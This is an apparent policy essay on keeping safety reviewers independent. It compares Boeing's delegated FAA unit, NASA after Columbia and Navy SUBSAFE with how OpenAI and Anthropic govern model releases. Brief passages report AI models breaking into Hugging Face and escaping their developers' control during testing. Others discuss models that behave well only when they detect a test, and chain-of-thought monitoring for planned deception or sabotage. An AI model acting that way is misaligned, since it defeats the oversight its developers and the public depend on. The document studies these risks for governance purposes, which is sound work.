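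The ODA programme also loosened the representatives' ties to the regulator. Previously the FAA appointed them individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact there. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed them, and its managers and advisers handled most communication with the FAA's experts. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives under the earlier system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. Under ODA, they had more reason to worry about their managers at Boeing.

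### How managers could press them

In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties over Boeing's plant in South Carolina. It alleged that managers had harassed unit members to speed up aircraft inspections and had threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). When a manager in the unit filed a report of undue pressure, Boeing allegedly refused to interview that person for a promotion. Boeing later agreed to pay the FAA $6.6 million in penalties, about $1.2 million of it to settle the August 2020 allegations and the rest for failing to meet its obligations under a 2015 settlement over earlier compliance failures.

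A Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee, suggests that such pressure was common. More than 520 representatives took part, and 39% said they had encountered undue pressure. Four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of representing the FAA while serving as Boeing's technical experts.

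Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but they may still have been afraid to do so. A better reason to treat the survey results with caution is that only about a third of the representatives answered, assuming the unit was as large then as in 2019. Those with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

### Warnings that never reached the FAA

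The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Several of Boeing's representatives had known about problems with MCAS years earlier.

In 2016 one of the representatives asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a Boeing test pilot had struggled with it in flight. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". Several representatives also knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. None of the representatives told the FAA about either problem, and no rule specifically required them to.

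The House committee's report does not show that anyone threatened these representatives over MCAS. The rules allowed them to raise a concern with colleagues and accept the answer. Their veto covered only compliance with written requirements, which a dangerous feature could meet. A direct route to the FAA might have helped more than a promise not to punish them, because the regulator's specialists could have asked more broadly whether the design was safe.

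The committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. The FAA's expert panel later heard that Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements that overturned decisions by unit members and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.

### New reporting lines, old supervisors

In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its unit from the design engineers and business divisions, and placed it under a new chief aerospace safety officer. The next year it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. After a year-long review that included more than 250 interviews, the panel found that these changes had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation.

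Boeing managers could still punish members of the unit that did work for the FAA, through salary or through the ranking that determined whom Boeing would furlough first. Members described limits on their careers, reassignments they had not requested and a change in how their bosses behaved after they raised a concern. Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

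The separation also caused problems. Some unit members and ordinary engineers hesitated to discuss whether a design complied, because arguing could look like interference. In some parts of Boeing, unit members could not exchange information openly with designers early in a project, when changing a design is easiest. Experienced members were also retiring or leaving, and the panel worried that Boeing was not replacing them. The panel could not tell how well the reforms worked overall, because Boeing supplied no measurements of their effect.

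Product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing senior executives' annual bonus award for 2022. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The FAA took back from Boeing the right to issue the certificates that declare finished aircraft safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In 2022 it also renewed Boeing's broader authorisation for only three years instead of the usual five, partly because it wanted to see progress on interference and independence. A letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), describes these actions and cites a government inspector's count of 34 allegations of undue pressure. The count alone does not show whether conditions were getting worse, because more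 allegations can mean more pressure or more willingness to report it.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The pressure came at least two years after Boeing changed the reporting lines.

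The FAA (2025) nevertheless renewed the authorisation for another three years from June 2025. That September, the FAA let Boeing certify some finished aircraft again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Their findings on quality were comparable over eight months, so the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

The alternating weeks provide better evidence than another survey of employees' opinions, because they compare Boeing's unit with inspectors whom Boeing does not pay. But Boeing knew that the FAA was making the comparison and had a strong reason to behave well. The certificates confirm only that each aircraft matches its approved design, so a perfect inspection of this kind would have passed a MAX with MCAS, since the flaw was in the design.

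### Columbia and the engineers who asked for pictures

NASA had no shareholders, but it still had budgets and launch dates to meet. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They expected the engineers to show that this strike was dangerous, which was very hard to do without the pictures.

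*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) says the official investigation blamed budgets, schedule pressure, politics and complacent management. Warwick reported that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, told PBS that the shuttle programme had come to emphasise cost and schedule. This pressure acted mostly through what managers regarded as normal and whom they asked for proof, so a rule against giving orders to safety staff would have left much of it in place.

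After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, whose staff lacked money, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found many of the same weaknesses, though it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA headquarters would fund it, so that the shuttle programme could not cut its budget. The authority would verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and only it could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*. It would also decide which faults counted as anomalies, so shuttle managers could no longer declare a recurring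 fault, such as foam loss, to be normal.

### What NASA built

NASA first gave selected engineers formal warrants to make technical decisions under its chief engineer. It soon replaced this with a broader system in which engineering, safety and medical staff each have their own line of authority and funding separate from the projects they judge. If they disagree with a project manager, they can appeal through successive levels up to NASA's administrator.

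In 2005 an outside group reviewing NASA's return to flight accepted the agency's reorganisation plan, but seven members wrote separately that NASA's leaders had disappointed them and that old habits persisted. In July 2005, on the first flight after the loss of Columbia, foam again came off the shuttle's external tank.

The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch anyway, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two objectors recorded their disagreement but did not try to stop the flight, and Discovery returned safely.

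In one respect this was a great improvement on 2003, because Griffin, who made the decision, heard directly from the people who objected. But he was also responsible for keeping the shuttle flying, and he could overrule both of them. The safe return does not show that he was right about the risk, since most flights with a dangerous flaw also return safely.

### Submarines that three groups must approve

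In April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and let in seawater. Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out and help a submarine surface after flooding.

SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. A programme manager must deliver the submarine on time and within budget. A technical authority sets the requirements and approves any departures from them. A safety and quality office checks the evidence that the shipyard has met them. Each can withhold certification. If a valve falls short of its specification, the programme manager can pick the cheapest remedy, but only from those the technical authority considers safe. The shipyard must also record a measurement or test for every critical part, because an engineer's assurance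 is not enough.

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968. The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and no submarine with that certification has sunk at sea.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier submarines were primitive and sank for reasons the programme does not address. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: one after a battery explosion, one in a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher's loss was clearly of the kind that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If the danger of such a loss had stayed the same from 1945 to 2026, and exactly one had occurred, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of it happening before SUBSAFE began. Crew training and submarine design also improved over the same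 period. The record is therefore consistent with a very effective programme, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from dividing authority.

SUBSAFE can also miss fraud. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at an American foundry falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. All three groups could have refused to certify the submarines, but none of them knew the records were false.

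### When advice becomes authority

Safety staff have authority over a decision when no one can make it without their agreement. SUBSAFE's technical authority has this power, but NASA's chief engineer in 2006 could only make the administrator overrule an objection openly. As of 2024, OpenAI's safety committees likewise left release decisions to the company's leaders and board.

A veto is worth less if the people who hold it can be punished for using it. NASA protected its technical staff partly by funding them separately from the projects they judge. Members of Boeing's unit had the formal power to refuse, but managers could penalise them for using it through their salaries and careers. For people inside a company, protection therefore has to cover promotions, assignments and redundancies as well as the unit's budget, and it has to continue after they return to an ordinary job.

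Technical knowledge matters just as much. An international review of the MAX, which the House committee quotes, found only two FAA technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". A reviewer who knows less than the producer has to rely on the producer's account of the risk, and may veto too rarely or at the wrong time.

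At Alder, the invented AI company, a SUBSAFE-style system would require three signatures before a launch. The head of product would sign for the schedule and budget. A technical authority would set a limit beforehand on how often a model may reveal a password, and a separate office would check Noor's test records against that limit. The head of product could repair the model or remove its access to passwords, but could not raise the limit two weeks before launch.

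Alder would find the limit harder to set than the Navy does. Engineers can calculate the pressure a hull must withstand and test a piece of steel until it breaks. For many dangers of AI models there is no agreed equivalent, so the technical authority would have to rely more on judgement. The head of product could then dispute every refusal as a matter of opinion, which would give the chief executive an excuse to make the decision instead.

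## Safety teams and release decisions in AI companies

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model, with advice from the people who test it. Neither company gives its testers a power like that of the Navy's technical authority, which can refuse to certify a submarine. Both companies have overseers who can intervene in some cases, but these overseers learn about a model mainly from the executives whose decisions they review.

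### Who judges whether a model is safe

OpenAI still makes release decisions much as it did in 2024. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top executives approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives' decisions. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability already needs them during development.

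In September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters, a reporter at The Verge. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. But the committee relies on OpenAI's leadership to brief it on the tests of each major model. Caputo criticised a similar dependence in 2024.

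OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, adds few outside checks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but the company itself judges what is acceptable. It may consult outside experts but does not have to. In Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish company, a separate legal entity within the same group, oversees these risks.

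The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires staff to write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and the riskiest ones that Anthropic uses internally. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the board, normally receive the report after that decision.

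The exception is a decision that rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already create it. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves, which gives them a veto. Competition makes this argument more tempting than any other.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions, interprets the company's scaling policy, and receives reports of violations. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, divides such jobs among separate groups. Anthropic reduces the conflict of interest by letting staff report anonymously to another executive, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

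Anthropic must also get an outside review if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the executives have acted. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

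METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine, including those of the three companies discussed here, contained conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A February 2025 version of the framework left internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response. A right to approve is stronger than OpenAI's right to recommend, but the councils are part of the company whose models they judge.

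### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has tried both keeping a safety team separate and merging it with other teams. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received the 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

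OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public pledge of computing power, but it still had to ask management for chips. The pledge included no yearly schedule, and OpenAI published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was kept.

The reorganisation of July 2026 then put research and safety under one executive. The main argument for merging them is that some dangers arise during training, and a tester who sees only the finished model can do little about them. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read it for signs that a model is planning to deceive or sabotage. A new design or training method can make this reasoning less informative, and by the time an outside tester notices, the company may have spent months on the model. A safety researcher who works alongside the training team can object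 while the design is still a proposal.

The argument against merging research and safety under one head is that the chief executive may never hear about disagreements between them. If the two have separate heads, the chief executive has to settle their disputes and so hears both sides. A joint head can settle them privately and send up a single recommendation. NASA's administrator overruled his safety chief in 2006, but he knew about the safety chief's objection when he did so.

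Safety staff can get early access by working beside the training team every day, while someone with no responsibility for launches sets their pay and passes their objections to the board. Boeing's experience suggests that separate management is the hard part, because some of its engineers kept answering to their old supervisors.

OpenAI has slowed down several times since the merger. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. It had reached that conclusion the night before (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential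 Data* reported that around the start of October OpenAI cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

These decisions show that a merged department can still hold back products. They are weaker evidence of how it would behave without public pressure, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the August measures partly to the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its models might by then have reached the highest threshold in the existing version.

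### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the time of the cancelled launch, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

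Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

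In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni took their case to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Balesni had been working with other companies on a shared commitment not to build models that people can't monitor. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had accidentally opened a confidential email in an executive's inbox. She had already asked the IT department to remove her access to the inbox, and she says she reported the mistake within minutes. The three worried that colleagues would now be afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

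OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. A leak investigation could produce the same pattern, since investigators who suspect several colleagues may find a different violation by each. A leaker would also use disappearing messages, but so would many people who value their privacy. Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot tell which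 account is right.

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the team, also over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing the researchers, but their letter reached the Safety and Security Committee only after they had lost their jobs. A rule requiring the committee to approve dismissals of safety staff would have let independent directors examine the evidence first. Employees might then have trusted the outcome even if the details stayed secret.

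The dispute also involves a conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny that new reporting lines can't remove. A model's design affects whether people can monitor its reasoning, and it is one of the company's most valuable secrets. A researcher who warns outsiders about a dangerous design will probably reveal something about how it works. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to punish leaks, but strict secrecy prevents outsiders from judging the warning.

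### An internal auditor who reports to the board

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a system borrowed from other industries that divides responsibility for risk between three groups. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks from day to day. Specialists, such as a safety or compliance team, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs and report to the board rather than to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that such auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

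At Alder, the invented AI company, an internal auditor would check that Noor's team got the model on time, that the launch committee read her report as she wrote it, and that nobody changed "serious flaw" to "known limitation". The auditor would not repeat her test for leaked passwords, and would report the findings directly to Alder's directors.

An auditor of this kind would give OpenAI's committee a source of information other than the executives who brief it. Anthropic already has parts of this system. It reviews its own compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't cover whether executives' decisions were sound, so a reckless decision would pass if the executive had read every report on time.

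Many British banks used the three lines of defence, with regulators' encouragement, but in 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the system had promoted a misplaced sense of security. In an AI company, an internal auditor is still an employee, and may know too little about training models to contradict the people who do it.

### Outside evaluators with employees' access

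In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and called for slower progress. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's knowledge. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished products, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI on the same day, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

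METR had already tried a short version at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying how the models had behaved. METR then published a detailed report.

Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic employees should share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architectures. OpenAI has run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. On 9 October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Anthropic has therefore gone further towards keeping its promise, but its evaluators may not see the model architectures on which monitoring depends.

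Embedded evaluators solve several problems Noor would have at an outside institute. They can examine unfinished models and find tests that the company ran but left out of its report. They still lack the power to stop a launch. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She also wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests and a duty to fix what the testers find.

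The evaluators may also be close to the companies they judge. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that outsiders need to see what happens inside. Someone with this background knows where to look, which the FAA had serious trouble knowing at Boeing. But a recruit from an AI company may have friends there, hold its shares or hope to return. Anthropic bars people with a financial interest or close personal ties from reviewing its Risk Reports, and the same rule would make sense for embedded evaluators.

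### A standards body owned by no one company

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' safety promises and help developers test models before release, according to ETV Bharat. The companies were considering whether it should also test models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

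The founders of the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic safety group hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google had suggested a stronger, US-backed body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator, which answers to the SEC and can fine firms or expel them from the industry. Without government backing, a body could impose such penalties only if its members agreed to be bound, and a company that disliked a verdict might leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination altogether.

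A common standard could still make separation inside each company more effective. An executive who overrules a safety team today can argue that reasonable people disagree about what is safe enough. That argument would be harder to make if rivals had accepted the same limit in advance, and the company would lose less by delaying a release. The companies that set up a body to oversee the standard would presumably also fund it, so it would still depend on them for money.

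### Changes that management can reverse

Amodei announced further measures in late November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

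Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can help with research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Without such a wait, a company that tests models only before public release may use them internally for months before testing them. Two weeks gives testers time to find an obvious problem before the model starts writing its successor's code, but it is probably too short to identify a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

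The main thing OpenAI reallocated was computing power. Constantin reported in August that its new monitoring has a 20% overhead, which happens to match the share of computing power OpenAI once promised the superalignment team. But this power is used to monitor models at work, not to research how to control future ones.

These measures cost money, so they are stronger evidence of good intentions than a mission statement, but they may not last. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists Anthropic's steps under the heading "Voluntary Actions".

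| Measure | Progress by late 2026 | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employees' access at Anthropic | Agreement with METR | Anthropic, within the terms of the agreement |
| Evaluators with employees' access at OpenAI | Pilot, with further contracts in preparation | OpenAI, within the terms of any contract |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | The founding companies |
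| Transfer of staff to safety work at Anthropic | Under way | Anthropic's management |
| 14-day wait before new models help build successors | Announced | Anthropic's management, unless the board makes it policy |
| Six-week training delay | Under way | Ends by itself in January |
| Extra monitoring at OpenAI | Running | OpenAI's management |

Some of the work will last even if Anthropic changes its mind. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws, and it would gain little by undoing either. It could much more easily move staff back to their previous work, especially if a rival releases a better model.

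A company can withdraw a formal safety commitment, as Anthropic did. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to delay when it has a clear lead, but not when competitors are close behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped alone, Fortune (2026) reported. He may be right, since the least careful company would then set the pace. But the change removed the promise to pause in the situation where commercial pressure is strongest.

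California's law on frontier AI makes commitments harder to ignore, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can still rewrite the framework, however. OpenAI has committed to publishing and justifying material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after it takes effect. Anthropic keeps the framework required by law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

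Legislation could take these decisions away from management. OpenAI supports a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. Amodei has called for regulators who can block the release, training or internal use of a model whose risks are unacceptable. However, Wiblin objects that a draft bill Anthropic circulated privately would still mostly leave the company to decide for itself when to stop. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt training. The secretary would have to convince a single federal court that the danger was imminent, and prove the case again every 45 days. Anthropic said it would rewrite the parts that limit the powers of the states.

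## Charities, trusts and special boards above a commercial AI company

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic can reverse many of their companies' safety measures without approval from anyone above them. A charity above OpenAI and a trust above Anthropic could object. This arrangement changes only who the managers answer to, so researchers and sales staff still work for the same managers.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

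OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab that meant to make its findings public and royalty-free. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money its models required, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI promised it a share of future profits, capped at 100 times the initial investment, so Microsoft could have earned up to $100 billion on its first billion. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and Microsoft got no seat on it.

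In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid" (Board Agenda, 2023). About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the board gave in, Altman returned, and the directors came under pressure to resign.

In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional business, with shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI proposed to remove the non-profit's control over the business. It dropped that part of the plan in 2025 after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

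OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the group's shares. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

The Foundation has no shareholders, but it has a financial interest in OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make a quarter of the company worth about $213 billion. Stopping a profitable model may reduce the value of the Foundation's own endowment, so its directors have a conflict of interest even if they gain nothing personally.

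### What the attorneys general required

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in most detail. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or to give other shareholders a vote on directors.

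On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh both. But somebody has to decide which questions count as safety questions, and executives could present a launch date as a commercial matter even when the testers want more time.

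The Safety and Security Committee, which has had authority over launches since 2024, is part of the Foundation's board. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions, and confirms that it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. He therefore depends less on separate briefings from executives, though he may still know only what they tell the board.

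The two boards are far less separate than the two legal entities. The conditions required only two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal. The assessment also points out that two of the nine, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Owning the shares doesn't prove that either man influenced the contract.

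Having the same people on both boards lets the Foundation's directors learn what the company is doing and makes the two boards less likely to issue contradictory orders. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both to take yearly training on their duty to the mission. But a director who has approved a launch schedule at the company will find it awkward to stop the launch at the Foundation.

A critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but it could not make the decision last. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decisions to pause training and cancel a launch in 2026.

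The Foundation can also give up its control, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to surrender the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and must warn the state of any material change to the committee's authority. Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

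Critics have also objected to OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The legal effect is probably small, because the memorandum relies on the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware describes that mission as including safe development.

### Who can enforce the conditions

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for turning it into a money-making business. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether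 OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. Musk said he would appeal. The Miami Herald reported that Gonzalez Rogers thought he might struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict therefore did not settle the main question, and it showed how hard a private lawsuit can be. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

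The California and Delaware justice departments have both investigated OpenAI since its models broke into Hugging Face. California served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Delaware has also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

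California went further in November and sued the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and obstructed the state's inquiry. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

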